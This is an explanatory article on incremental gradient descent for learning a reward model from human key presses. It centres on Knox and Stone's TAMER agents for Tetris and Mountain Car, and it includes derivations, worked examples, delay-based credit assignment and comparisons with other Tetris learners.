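# Incremental gradient descent for learning a reward model from a stream of human feedback

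## Learning to predict a person's reward as it arrives

Incremental gradient descent fits a model to data one example at a time. For each example, it shifts the model's adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the error on that example. Computer scientists have used it to train agents (programs that repeatedly observe a situation and pick an action) from the reactions of a person who watches them. The person signals approval or disapproval, and each signal becomes a number called the human reward. The method uses these numbers to fit a reward model, a function that predicts how much human reward an action would earn in a given situation. The agent then prefers the actions with the highest predicted reward.

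In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had nine people train a program to play Tetris. In this game, blocks of different shapes fall one at a time into a grid, the player chooses where each one lands, and any completely filled row disappears. The program chose the placements while the person watched. As each piece fell, the trainer could judge the placement of the previous one by pressing 'p' for good or 'n' for bad. Extra presses made the judgement stronger, and the trainer could also press nothing. Knox and Stone explained the keys and gave the trainers a few hints on strategy, but told them nothing about how the program learned.

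These signals are sparse. Most trainers had stopped pressing keys by the end of the fifth of ten games because they did not think they could get the agent to play any better. Silence is also ambiguous, since the trainer may be content, distracted or out of the room. Knox and Stone therefore do not update the model when the signal is zero, and treat the action as an unlabelled sample. If they had treated silence as a reward of zero, each placement after the trainer left would have moved its predicted reward towards zero, and an agent playing alone would slowly have unlearned what the trainer had taught it.

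### Why fit a model at all

An agent can also learn from a person's reward without predicting it. Knox and Stone review two earlier projects that took this approach, one with a learner in a virtual kitchen and one with Cobot, a software character in an online text world. Both programs gave the human reward directly to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and built no explicit model of the person.

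The kitchen agent kept its estimates in a table, with a separate entry for each situation and action. That works when there are few situations, but a Tetris grid of 10 by 20 cells can be filled in 2²⁰⁰ ways, about 10⁶⁰, and a trainer will see almost none of them. The agent also has to compare all the legal placements of the current piece before it makes one, so it needs predictions for moves that nobody has yet watched or judged. A model with a modest number of adjustable parameters can make these predictions, because a press about one board, whether correct or mistaken, changes the predictions for every board that resembles it.

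The other reason to learn a model is that people eventually stop giving feedback. After the trainers in the Tetris experiment stopped, their agents kept playing with the model they had already learned. The more recent *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) gives the same motive for its predecessor, GUIDE. According to the paper, most real-time methods assume that the person stays involved throughout, whereas GUIDE fits a regression model to the feedback and uses it to supply training signals after the person leaves. GUIDE's model generates reward for an agent that is still learning, while Knox and Stone's model chooses the actions directly.

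### From a board to a number

A state, written s, is the situation the agent faces, such as the current board and the falling piece. An action, written a, is what the agent does in that state, such as placing the piece in a particular position. The model receives the state and action only as a feature vector, a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d) that describes the two together. Someone has to choose the features, and that choice limits what the model can learn.

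A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

predicted reward = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The agent learns only the weights w. Suppose a small Tetris model has two features: the number of holes a placement creates (empty cells with a block somewhere above them) and the number of rows it clears. A placement that creates two holes and clears one row has x = (2, 1). If the weights are currently w = (−0.5, 0.4), the model predicts −0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = −0.6, which is mild disapproval.

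The trainer presses 'n' once, which in this example counts as a human reward of h = −1. The prediction error is the reward received minus the reward predicted:

prediction error = h − w·x = −1 − (−0.6) = −0.4

The squared error on this sample is (h − w·x)² = 0.16. Squaring penalizes errors in either direction, and it penalizes one large error more than several small ones with the same total.

The gradient of the squared error, written ∇(h − w·x)², has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the squared error would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so the learner moves the weights the opposite way to reduce the error. The change in w is −α times the gradient, where the learning rate α is a small positive number that controls the size of the step. Knox and Stone suggest a learning rate of 0.01 or less to readers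 who want to build such an agent. For a linear model, the update can be written in a single line.

### One sample, all samples, or a fresh fit

After n presses there are n labelled samples, (x₁, h₁) to (xₙ, hₙ), where each xᵢ is now a feature vector. The natural target is the weights w that minimize the total squared error, Σ(hᵢ − w·xᵢ)². A learner can search for these weights in several ways, which differ in what it must keep in memory.

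Each step of ordinary gradient descent computes the gradient of the whole sum, which means going through all n stored samples, and it takes many steps to get close to the minimum. A one-sample update uses only the gradient of the term for the newest press, and the agent can then discard the sample. Refitting recomputes the best weights directly from all the samples stored so far. For a linear model, this means solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per weight.

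Incremental updates can give the same result as a least-squares refit on all the labels. Suppose a model predicts the same reward for every action, and the trainer presses 'p', 'n', 'p', 'p', giving the labels +1, −1, +1, +1. If the prediction starts at 0 and moves 1/k of the way towards the label after the k-th press, it goes to 1, then 0, then 1/3, then 1/2. The last value is the average of the four labels, which is also the least-squares solution. Recht and Ré (2012), in *Beneath the valley of the noncommutative arithmetic-geometric mean inequality*, show that for a list of any length, one pass with steps of 1/k reaches the optimum exactly, provided that each sample is used once. If the learner instead draws n samples at random with replacement, it misses some labels and repeats others, leaving an expected squared error of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the labels. The exact match also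 depends on the shrinking steps. With a constant step size α, later presses count more than earlier ones, which can help if the trainer's standards change.

"Incremental" and "stochastic" gradient descent both name the one-sample step, but the literature uses the terms somewhat inconsistently. For Recht and Ré, the incremental gradient method follows one term of the sum at a time in any order, and it becomes stochastic gradient descent when the order is uniformly random. *Why Random Reshuffling Beats Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2015) reserves "incremental" for a fixed cycle through the data. When a live trainer supplies the samples, both names describe the same computation on the newest press. "Incremental" emphasizes handling samples in the order they arrive, while "stochastic" emphasizes random sampling, which most of the convergence theory assumes.

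The emphasis affects how much of that theory carries over. If the learner draws samples uniformly from a stored set, the one-sample gradient is on average the full gradient divided by n, so its errors tend to cancel. This isn't guaranteed for a person's presses, which can come in runs. For example, Knox and Stone gave their Tetris trainers several hints, including to punish anything related to a pattern they disliked, and a trainer who follows that hint will produce a run of 'n' presses on similar boards. Recht and Ré cite earlier work in which deterministic orders converge exponentially more slowly than random ones in bad cases, and *Incremental Gradient, Subgradient, and Proximal Methods for Convex Optimization* (2015), a survey, argues by analysis that uniform sampling is better than a fixed cycle. Those results concern a learner that can go back over a stored dataset and choose its order.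 An agent that uses each press once can't do this, so the results are a reason for caution but don't predict how badly it will do.

### Where the rule comes from

The one-sample step began in statistics. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, gave a procedure for finding the setting at which a noisy response averages a target value, without knowing how the response depends on the setting. The procedure changes the setting after every observation, in proportion to the gap between target and response. The factors of proportion must shrink fast enough for their squares to have a finite sum, but slowly enough for the factors themselves to add up to infinity, as the sequence 1/n does. Widrow and Hoff (1960), in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, corrected the weights of a linear model after each pattern. The operator of their machine, Adaline, set a pattern on a 4 by 4 array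 of toggle switches and the desired answer, +1 or −1, on another switch, then read the error off a meter and adjusted 17 dials by equal amounts until the error was gone. Widrow and Hoff showed that this procedure follows the gradient of the squared error for a single pattern, and that the machine needs to store only the weights. The rule is now called least mean squares or the delta rule. Knox and Stone (2008) applied it to human reward in *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a framework in which an agent models human reward and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The model learns to predict the trainer's opinion, rather than a known correct answer like the one Adaline's operator entered.

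### Why TAMER treats reward as a label

An agent that acts, receives reward and acts again seems to call for reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises return, the sum of all future rewards. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. It is hard to work out which past action deserves the credit or blame for a reward. In a game, a badly placed piece may cause a loss fifty pieces later, and a learner that sees only the score has to trace the loss back through every move in between.

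Knox and Stone assume that an attentive trainer has already done this work. Someone who knows Tetris can see a piece laid flat so as to leave a deep gap for a long bar, and press 'p' straight away, although no row has cleared. The press takes the future into account, so the agent need not. On this view human reward directly labels recent behaviour, and learning to predict it is supervised learning, the ordinary business of fitting a function to inputs with known answers. The agent maximises the predicted immediate reward, which amounts to setting γ to 0. The conversion is short enough that Knox and Stone could publish it as a recipe for existing reinforcement learning programs: set the discount factor to zero, replace the environment's reward with the person's, always take the action with the best prediction, and skip the update when the person is silent. (The recipe also removes the usual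 machinery for spreading reward over earlier actions, and applies as it stands only when actions come a second or more apart.)

If the model ranks the available actions in the same order as the trainer would, the agent behaves exactly as it would with a perfect model, even if the predicted rewards are the wrong size. This helps because a person provides few samples and the steps are small. The agent also doesn't usually need to try random actions to discover better ones. When it keeps making a move that the trainer dislikes, the repeated 'n' presses lower that move's predicted reward until another move has a higher one. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in their experiments, though they note that it fails if the trainer does not know about the better action or cannot tell what it is worth.

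Later research has questioned the assumption. Knox's doctoral dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, compared agents that discount future human reward to different degrees, and found that the success of training depended on the combination of the discounting and how positive the person's reward was. If praise outweighs criticism, an agent that adds up future reward may do best by repeating a loop of approved actions and never finishing the task, which Knox called the "positive circuits" problem. An agent with γ = 0 has no reason to repeat the loop for the sake of later praise, which is an advantage for TAMER. But Knox also identified ways around the problem and thought they pointed towards methods more effective than TAMER, so a discount factor of zero seems workable but not necessarily best.

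The more basic objection is that people judge an action against what they have come to expect from the agent. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this reading to work from 2013 and 2017, and to the COACH algorithm, which treats human feedback as an advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than the agent's current behaviour. A trainer might press 'p' twice for a tidy placement while the agent is still clumsy, and not press it an hour later, when tidy placements have become routine. The state, the action and the feature vector are the same in both cases, so a reward model that takes only those as input cannot represent the difference and has to keep adjusting its weights as the labels change.

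## A Tetris agent trained by key presses: the update rule

To derive the update, it is convenient to write the loss on a single press as half the squared error:

L(w) = ½(h − w·x)²

Consider one weight, wᵢ, and hold the others still. Inside the bracket, wᵢ appears only in the term −wᵢxᵢ, so the bracket changes at the rate −xᵢ as wᵢ grows. Differentiating the square brings down a factor of 2, which the ½ cancels. That leaves

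∂L/∂wᵢ = −(h − w·x)xᵢ

and, for all the weights together, the gradient −(h − w·x)x. The step is −α times this gradient, so the two minus signs cancel:

w ← w + α(h − w·x)x

Knox and Stone's 2008 pseudocode contains exactly this line, applied to one weight at a time. The ½ doesn't affect what the agent can learn. Without it, the gradient would be twice as large, and a learning rate of 0.005 would produce the same updates that 0.01 does here.

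The prediction error, h − w·x, sets the direction of the change and, together with α, its size. If the model predicted the press exactly, the weights don't change. Otherwise, each weight changes in proportion to its feature's value in x. A weight whose feature is zero stays the same, a feature twice as large as another changes its weight twice as much, and a negative feature moves its weight in the opposite direction.

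The placement from earlier created two holes and cleared one row. The model predicted −0.6 for it, and the trainer gave −1. With α = 0.01, the step is 0.01 × (−0.4) × (2, 1) = (−0.008, −0.004), so the weights go from (−0.5, 0.4) to (−0.508, 0.396). The model now predicts −0.62 for that placement, and the error shrinks from −0.4 to −0.38. In general, one update multiplies the error on its own sample by 1 − α‖x‖², where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared features. Here that sum is 5 and the factor is 0.95, so the trainer would have to judge the same placement about 45 times to reduce the error by 90%.

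The sign of the step depends on the error, not on which key the trainer presses. Suppose the model predicts −2 for a move because the trainer used to press 'n' twice for it, but now the trainer presses 'n' once. The error is −1 − (−2) = +1, so the update raises the move's predicted reward. A mild reprimand after harsher ones therefore encourages the move, which a trainer who doesn't know the rule may not expect.

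### From a falling piece to a changed weight

Knox and Stone describe each Tetris board with features that other researchers had used in the 1990s: the heights of the ten columns, the height of the tallest column, the nine absolute differences in height between neighbouring columns, and the number of holes. They give the total as 22, but their list adds up to 21. Algorta and Şimşek also count 21 in their 2019 survey, *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*.

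The model doesn't receive these numbers directly. Its input is the change that a placement makes to them. For each piece, the agent goes through the following steps:

1. A subroutine lists the legal final positions of the piece. The agent never decides on single moves to the left or right. According to Algorta and Şimşek, the median number of possible placements in Tetris is 17.
2. For each placement, the agent works out the board that would result, with the piece in position and any full rows removed. It looks no further, because the game draws the next piece at random.
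3. It subtracts the features of the current board from those of the resulting board. The difference is the feature vector x of that placement.
4. It computes w·x for every placement and makes the one with the highest value, breaking ties at random. All the weights start at zero, so the first placement is random.
5. While the next piece falls, the trainer judges the placement, and the program combines the presses into one number, h.
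6. If h is not zero, the agent applies the update, using the x of the placement that the trainer judged. If h is zero, it leaves the weights as they are.

The trainer judges each placement while the next piece is falling, so the agent makes one more placement before it receives the feedback. Knox and Stone point out that the agent can therefore repeat a bad move once before the first key press against that move takes effect. This delay causes problems in faster tasks but not in Tetris, where the program knows which placement the trainer is judging.

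The agent works with changes in features because the choice of input affects what the weights learn from a press. For fixed weights, the agent would choose the same placement either way, since every placement on a given board has the same starting features, and subtracting the same numbers from each option can't alter their order. Suppose a board has 8 holes and its tallest column has 12 blocks, and the trainer presses 'p' for a placement that clears a row, uncovers a hole and lowers the pile, leaving 7 holes and a height of 11. If the model took the resulting board as its input, with weights starting at zero and α = 0.01, this press would add 0.07 to the weight for holes and 0.11 to the weight for height. The model would then predict more approval for boards with more holes and taller piles. With changes as input, x is (−1, −1) and both weights go to −0.01, so the model correctly predicts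 more approval for placements that reduce holes and height.

Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, report that models of the state alone produced no appreciable learning in their work. Their explanation is that a trainer would have to get such a model to rank all boards correctly, which is extremely difficult even with fairly few boards. When the model also takes the action into account, the trainer only has to get the best action ranked first in each situation.

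Working with changes may also explain the missing 22nd feature. It may be the constant input, always equal to 1, that linear models often include. If Knox and Stone counted this constant, it had no effect, because its change is always zero.

### A worked example

The weights are easier to follow in a smaller model. Let x contain two numbers, the change in the number of holes and the change in the greatest height, and let α be 0.1, large enough for the effects to show within a few presses. The weights start at (0, 0).

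The agent's first placement creates one hole and raises the pile by two rows, so x = (1, 2). The trainer presses 'n'. The model predicted 0, so the error is −1 and the weights become 0.1 × (−1) × (1, 2) = (−0.1, −0.2).

Now suppose the agent must choose between two placements. Placement A raises the pile by one row and makes no hole, so x = (0, 1). Placement B makes a hole without raising the pile, so x = (1, 0). The model predicts −0.2 for A and −0.1 for B, so the agent chooses B. The trainer dislikes holes and presses 'n'. When the same choice comes up again, the agent still picks B, by a margin of 0.01, and the trainer presses 'n' again. After the second press, the agent switches to A.

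| Placement judged | Predicted reward | Human reward | Prediction error | Weights afterwards | New prediction for A | New prediction for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0 | −1 | −1 | (−0.1, −0.2) | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| B = (1, 0) | −0.1 | −1 | −0.9 | (−0.19, −0.2) | −0.2 | −0.19 |
| B = (1, 0) | −0.19 | −1 | −0.81 | (−0.271, −0.2) | −0.2 | −0.271 |

The agent's mistake began with the first press. The trainer may have objected only to the hole, but the agent couldn't tell that from a single number, and the update changed each weight in proportion to its feature. The pile had grown by two and the number of holes by one, so the weight on height changed twice as much as the weight on holes. The two presses against B then corrected this, because B changes only the number of holes.

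This division depends on the units of the features. If the programmer had measured height in pairs of rows, the first placement would have been (1, 1), and the press would have set the weights to (−0.1, −0.1). Placement A would then have been (0, 0.5), with a predicted value of −0.05 against −0.1 for B, and the agent would have chosen A straight away. In the one-sample update, the choice of units effectively sets a separate learning rate for each feature. A full least-squares refit makes the same predictions in any units once there are enough labels to determine the weights. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, advise bringing all features into roughly similar ranges. They found that this improved performance, and they suspect that the reason is the combination of small steps and few samples.

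The agent switched to A without any random exploration because criticism lowered its prediction for B. Praise raises the prediction, so a trainer who praises the first acceptable move gets stuck with it. If the trainer had pressed 'p' the first time the agent chose B, the error would have been 1 − (−0.1) = 1.1, the weight for holes would have risen to 0.01, and the agent would have kept choosing B without ever showing the trainer A.

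The hints that Knox and Stone gave their trainers fit this mechanism closely. One was that if the agent wasn't making a move the trainer wanted, the trainer could punish more often and praise less often until it did, and then reward the move heavily. The experiment can't show how well people do without that advice.

### Why silence is not a label

The update rule makes it clear why the agent shouldn't count silence as a reward of zero. With h = 0, the update would become

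w ← w − α(w·x)x

which pulls the prediction towards zero. Silence would therefore act as criticism of a move with a positive prediction, and as praise for a move with a negative one. In the worked example, after the first press, the agent chooses B with a prediction of −0.1. If the trainer had said nothing and the program had counted this as a reward of zero, the error would have been +0.1 and the weight for holes would have gone from −0.1 to −0.09. The trainer would have made holes slightly more attractive by looking away.

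Skipping the update when the reward is zero avoids this, but it also leaves the trainer no way to tell the agent that a move is neither good nor bad. If the model wrongly predicts −0.5 for a harmless move, silence won't correct it, and the trainer has to press 'p' even though the move deserves no particular praise. If the program adds presses together, a 'p' and an 'n' on the same placement sum to zero, so the agent ignores both. This helps a trainer who pressed the wrong key, but it discards the opinion of one who saw something good and something bad in the same move.

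### The model only has to get the order right

After three presses the toy model chooses correctly between A and B, but it still predicts the labels poorly. The labels so far are −1 for (1, 2) and −1 for (1, 0), and the weights that fit both exactly are (−1, 0), meaning that the trainer objects to holes and doesn't care about height. The agent's weights are (−0.271, −0.2), so it predicts −0.271 for (1, 0), which the trainer labeled −1 every time, and it still penalizes height.

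Knox and Stone write the ranking condition from earlier in symbols. Let H(s, a) be the reward the trainer would give to action a in situation s, and Ĥ(s, a) the reward the model predicts. The model ranks actions as the trainer does if, for every pair of actions in every situation,

Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) if and only if H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂)

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes every prediction but not which action the agent chooses. The condition is stricter than a greedy agent needs. The agent takes only the highest-ranked action, so the model can mix up the second- and third-best actions without affecting behaviour.

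But the condition has to hold for every choice the agent faces, and the negative weight left on height can still lead to a wrong choice. Suppose the next choice is between B and a placement C that raises the pile by two rows without making a hole, so x = (0, 2). A trainer who objects only to holes would prefer C. The model predicts −0.4 for C and −0.271 for B, so the agent chooses B and makes the hole. Two more 'n' presses on B lower its prediction to −0.344 and then to −0.410, and only then does the agent choose C. The weight for height is still −0.2, because every press since the first has been for a placement that leaves the height unchanged.

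The loss doesn't match this condition, because the update reduces the squared error of the predictions, while the agent's behaviour depends on their order. Suppose a trainer would give 1 to one action and 0.8 to another. A model that predicts 0.8 and 0.9 has a total squared error of only 0.05 but picks the wrong action, while a model that predicts 0.5 and 0.1 has a total squared error of 0.74 and picks the right one. The mismatch would disappear if the model fit the trainer's rewards perfectly, but 21 weights are unlikely to fit a person's judgement of Tetris boards that well, so lowering the error doesn't guarantee better play.

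The condition also assumes that the trainer has a definite order in mind. Knox, Fasel and Stone doubt this, based on their informal observations. They think trainers usually have a set of behaviours they would accept as good enough. The set may grow when the trainer gets bored and shrink when the agent does better than expected. Having a set of acceptable behaviours makes the agent's task easier, since several rankings will satisfy the trainer, but training may stop when the trainer finds the behaviour tolerable, well short of the best the model could reach.

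### What nine trainers achieved

Nine people trained Tetris agents for Knox and Stone. Five knew artificial intelligence well, and four had no background in computer science. They practised first, for two runs according to the 2009 paper, and then trained a new agent for ten games. In the instructions, Knox and Stone estimated that this session would take about 15 minutes and promised the best trainer a choice of Russian vodka or a dinner.

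An untrained agent places its pieces at random and clears almost no rows. By the third game, the trained agents cleared an average of 65.89 rows per game. Feedback per game, measured as the total strength of the presses, rose until the third game as the games got longer. It then fell sharply, although the later games lasted about as long. Most of the agents played the second half of the session with fixed weights.

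These few games contained very little data by machine-learning standards. Each row has ten cells and each piece fills four, so clearing 66 rows takes about 165 pieces, and at most 50 more can be on the board when the game ends. Three games of that length would have roughly 500 to 650 placements, and the first games were shorter. The trainers left some placements unlabelled, so the agents learned 21 weights from a few hundred labels at most.

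Knox and Stone plotted the two groups of trainers separately to show that people without technical training can use the method. They say that properly comparing the groups would need far more data.

### The comparison with other learners

Knox and Stone compare their result with published results for programs that learn from the game's own score. They say their agent learned more than ten times faster than the best of these programs.

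| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at its peak | Games to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| RRL-KBR (relational reinforcement learning) | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The cross-entropy method is the most useful comparison because it tunes weights for the same 21 features. As Thiery and Scherrer (2009) explain in *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross Entropy*, the program draws 100 weight vectors at random from a bell-shaped distribution, plays one game with each, and keeps the ten that scored best. It then centres a new distribution on those ten, adds some random spread so that the search doesn't narrow too soon, and repeats. Its only feedback is the score of each whole game. It can't change anything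 until the first 100 games are over, so its zero at game 3 results from working in batches and doesn't reflect how well it learns afterwards.

At its peak, the cross-entropy player clears about 5,300 times as many lines as the agents that people trained. That ratio is uncertain because the original researchers ran each version of their experiment only once. When Thiery and Scherrer ran the record-scoring version ten times, the runs ended anywhere between 5,000 and 250,000 lines. Even the worst run cleared far more lines than TAMER. Some setting of the linear model's 21 weights ranks placements well enough to clear hundreds of thousands of lines, so the features don't rule out strong play. The agents that people trained didn't reach such a setting from the key presses they received, and Knox and Stone suspect that the constant learning rate was part of the reason.

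Algorta and Şimşek warn that Tetris scores are hard to compare across papers because they vary enormously from game to game and small differences in the rules have large effects. Thiery and Scherrer report that a controller hand-tuned by the programmer Pierre Dellacherie averaged 660,000 lines under the original rules, where a piece needs room to appear at the top of the grid, and 5.2 million under the simplified rules that most researchers use. Algorta and Şimşek also report that a 2005 version of the genetic algorithm was given the next piece as well as the current one. This gave it an advantage over programs that are given only the current piece, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

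The variation between games also affects the TAMER figure, which is an average of nine games, one for each trainer. In the experiment's best game, an agent cleared 809 lines, which added about 90 lines to the average for game 9. Thiery and Scherrer assume that Tetris scores follow a geometric distribution, in which the standard deviation is about as large as the mean, and so calculate a margin of ±37% for an average over 30 games. For nine games, the same assumption gives a margin of about ±67%, or roughly 22 to 110 lines. Differences in skill between the trainers could widen this margin. The improvement over random play is far too large to be due to chance, but the lead of 16 lines over the peak of RRL-KBR is well within the margin.

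The claim about speed is stronger, but it depends on which algorithms are included in the comparison. Jan Ramon and Kurt Driessens, who built RRL-KBR, had also tried a form of their algorithm that cleared about 42 lines by its third game. Knox and Stone mention this version but leave it out of the table because its creators had rejected it. By the fifth game it had unlearned what it knew, and it ended up playing worse than at random. So a program without a human trainer had come close to TAMER's score after the same number of games, but it was unstable. The table's entry for policy iteration, zero lines at game 3, is also questionable. According to the text of the 2009 paper, this method starts from hand-coded weights that already clear about 30 lines per game, and it reaches several thousand after about 50 games.

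TAMER's stability therefore matters, but the evidence for it is thin. Knox and Stone write that, of the Tetris learners that fit a function, only theirs clearly doesn't unlearn. In a footnote they add that this claim rests on training by one of the two authors, and not necessarily on the nine subjects, who usually stopped training once the agent was good enough. An agent that receives no presses makes no updates, so it can't unlearn. The steady scores in the later games therefore show that freezing the weights preserves the agent's skill, but not that the weights would have stayed good under another thousand presses. Freezing is still useful in practice because a person can stop the learning while the agent is playing well.

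Comparing the programs by number of games also ignores the person's contribution. A TAMER agent needs few games because its trainer already knows what a good placement looks like, and none of the other programs in the table gets feedback from a person as it plays. Dellacherie's controller is a fairer comparison because it also draws on a person's knowledge. Dellacherie, who described himself as an average player, put what he knew about the game into six features and their weights by trial and error. His controller cleared about 10,000 times as many lines as the TAMER agents, under harder rules than usual. However, he had to write a program, while the TAMER trainers only had to press two keys.

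### Later Tetris agents

The method could achieve higher scores than the low ones of 2008. Knox and Stone's *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* described an improved agent, built for a public demonstration in 2010, whose final performance was "anecdotally five to ten times as high", but it didn't say what they had changed.

In a larger study, *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (2015), Li, Whiteson and colleagues put a TAMER Tetris agent on the internet and analysed the results of 51 people, who could train it as often as they liked over seven days. This agent also made an incremental gradient update after each label and suspended learning when the trainer was silent. It had 46 features instead of 21, including the depths of wells (narrow gaps between columns) and the square of every basic feature. The researchers saved each agent's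 weights after every 200 placements and later tested them over 20 games without the trainer. In the control group, the final agents averaged 926.5 lines per game, about 14 times the 2008 figure. The richer features, longer training and software changes could each account for part of this increase, but the study wasn't designed to separate their effects.

Testing saved weights is also a better way to look for unlearning than watching agents after their trainers have stopped. The published averages don't settle whether agents unlearned, because when a trainer stopped early, Li and colleagues carried that agent's final score forward into the later averages. The curves therefore mix agents that were still learning with agents that had stopped.

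The two other groups in the study saw an extra chart during training. One chart showed the agent's scores in past games. The other showed how uncertain the agent was about its current move, which the program estimated from how much the board differed from boards that had already received feedback. People who saw the uncertainty chart pressed the keys far more than the control group, but their agents averaged only 645.1 lines. People who saw the scores also gave more feedback than the control group, and their agents averaged 1,241.8 lines. Neither difference from the control group is statistically significant. Li and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty chart distracted people, who pressed keys to bring the bar down instead of judging the placement. That explanation is consistent with the update rule, which fits the model to whatever number the trainer sends, regardless of why the trainer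 pressed the key.

None of these experiments compared the one-sample update with a refit on the same presses. With 21 weights and a few hundred labels, a computer of the time could have solved the least-squares problem in the time between pieces. The Tetris results show that one-sample updates can turn a few minutes of key presses into competent play, but leave open whether refitting would have made better use of them.

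## A Mountain Car agent: reward that arrives several actions late

Knox and Stone also had people train an agent for Mountain Car, a standard test problem for learning agents. Unlike the Tetris agent, this one acts too fast for trainers to judge one action at a time. A car starts between two steep hills and has to reach the top of one. It can't drive straight up, so it must rock back and forth until it has enough momentum. The state is the car's position and velocity. At each step, the agent accelerates one way, accelerates the other way or does neither.

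The agent picks an action about every 150 milliseconds. If a trainer takes 0.4 seconds to notice a bad move and press 'n', the agent has taken two or three more actions by then. The update rule from the Tetris agent needs a feature vector x to go with the reward h, and with this delay nobody can be sure which x to use.

Assigning the feedback to the newest action would often reward or penalize the wrong one. A sensible policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, so the push has to reverse each time the car stops and turns back. If the agent reverses too late, the trainer presses 'n', but by then the agent may be pushing the right way, and an update on the newest action would penalize the correction.

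Knox and Stone note that a programmer could slow the simulation, but this may change the task and may be impossible for a physical machine such as a helicopter. They haven't studied the exact speed at which a trainer can no longer label single actions, but they conclude from experience and from studies of human response times that several steps per second is too fast.

### Sharing one signal among recent actions

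Knox and Stone handle the uncertainty with a probability density f over the trainer's delay, the time between an event on the screen and the press that responds to it. They assume that each signal is aimed at exactly one action. The credit for a past step is then the probability that the signal was aimed at that step. If the step began t₂ seconds before the press and ended t₁ seconds before it, its credit is the area under f between those two times:

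c = ∫ f(t) dt, from t₁ to t₂

The credits of all the recent steps add up to 1. Knox and Stone always set f to zero below 0.2 seconds, because they assume people can't respond faster than that.

For Mountain Car, they used a uniform distribution from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, which makes every delay in that range equally likely. The range is 0.4 seconds wide, so f has a constant height of 1/0.4 = 2.5 inside it, and the credit for a step is 2.5 times the part of the step that falls in the range. If the signal arrives just as a step of 0.15 seconds ends, the credits are:

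| Step | Time before the signal (seconds) | Part between 0.2 and 0.6 (seconds) | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| One earlier | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Two earlier | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Three earlier | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The newest action gets no credit. In Knox and Stone's pseudocode, the program collects key presses once per step and reads the clock at that moment, so it treats every signal as arriving at a step boundary. This adds as much as 0.15 seconds to the trainer's real delay.

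Knox and Stone acknowledge that the assumption of a single target will sometimes be wrong, but they expect the effects to be small because the credit is spread over several steps anyway. That seems reasonable when a trainer objects to a brief mistake. But a swing of the car may last ten steps or more, and the program assigns credit only to actions from the previous 0.6 seconds. If a trainer presses 'p' to praise a whole swing, much of it will get no credit.

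The calculation also assumes that the trainer was equally likely to respond to any recent moment. Course slides from the University of Texas at Austin draw the delay density both forwards, from an event to the feedback it provokes, and backwards, from the feedback to the event. The reversed curve gives the right probabilities only under this assumption. People probably respond more to striking events, such as a push in the wrong direction, than to the ordinary steps around them. The credits depend only on timing, so they can't reflect this.

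### The credit-weighted update

The program multiplies the feature vector of each recent step by its credit and adds up the results:

z = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

The weights then change by the same rule as before, with z in place of x:

w ← w + α(h − w·z)z

The model is linear, so w·z equals c₁(w·x₁) + … + cₙ(w·xₙ), the average of the predictions for the candidate steps, weighted by how likely each step is to be the target. The update is therefore a gradient step on ½(h − w·z)², the squared difference between the signal and that average. Each candidate's features contribute to the update in proportion to its credit.

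A small example shows the effect. Let a model have two features, where x = (1, 0) means that the agent pushes with the car's motion and x = (0, 1) that it pushes against it. The weights start at zero and α is 0.1. The agent pushes against the motion for two steps and then with the motion for two steps, and the trainer's 'n' for the earlier mistake arrives at the end. With the credits from the table,

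z = 0.25 × (1, 0) + 0.375 × (0, 1) + 0.375 × (0, 1) = (0.25, 0.75)

The prediction was 0, so the error is −1 and the weights become (−0.025, −0.075). The agent now prefers to push with the motion, as the trainer wanted. Updating on the newest step alone would have given (−0.1, 0) and made the agent prefer the mistake.

The correct push still lost some predicted reward, and repeating the same signal wouldn't fix that. If the trainer kept pressing 'n' in exactly these circumstances, the weights would settle at (−0.4, −1.2), which ranks the actions correctly but gives both a negative predicted reward. Correcting this takes a signal that follows a different mix of recent steps. If the trainer presses 'p' after the agent has pushed with the motion for a while, then z = (1, 0), the error is 1.025 and the weights go from (−0.025, −0.075) to (0.0775, −0.075). The correct push now has a positive predicted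 reward, because this press credited that action alone.

Ambiguous signals also move the predictions less. When all the candidate steps have the same features, z equals x and the update rule is the same as in Tetris. When the features differ, averaging them makes z shorter. In the example, the sum of the squared entries of z is 0.625 instead of 1, so an update removes only 6.25% of the error on the signal that prompted it, compared with 10% when the signal's target is known.

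Handling the delay takes little extra memory or computation. The program keeps the feature vectors of the last four steps and drops each one when it becomes too old to receive credit. It still takes one gradient step per signal and can discard z and h afterwards.

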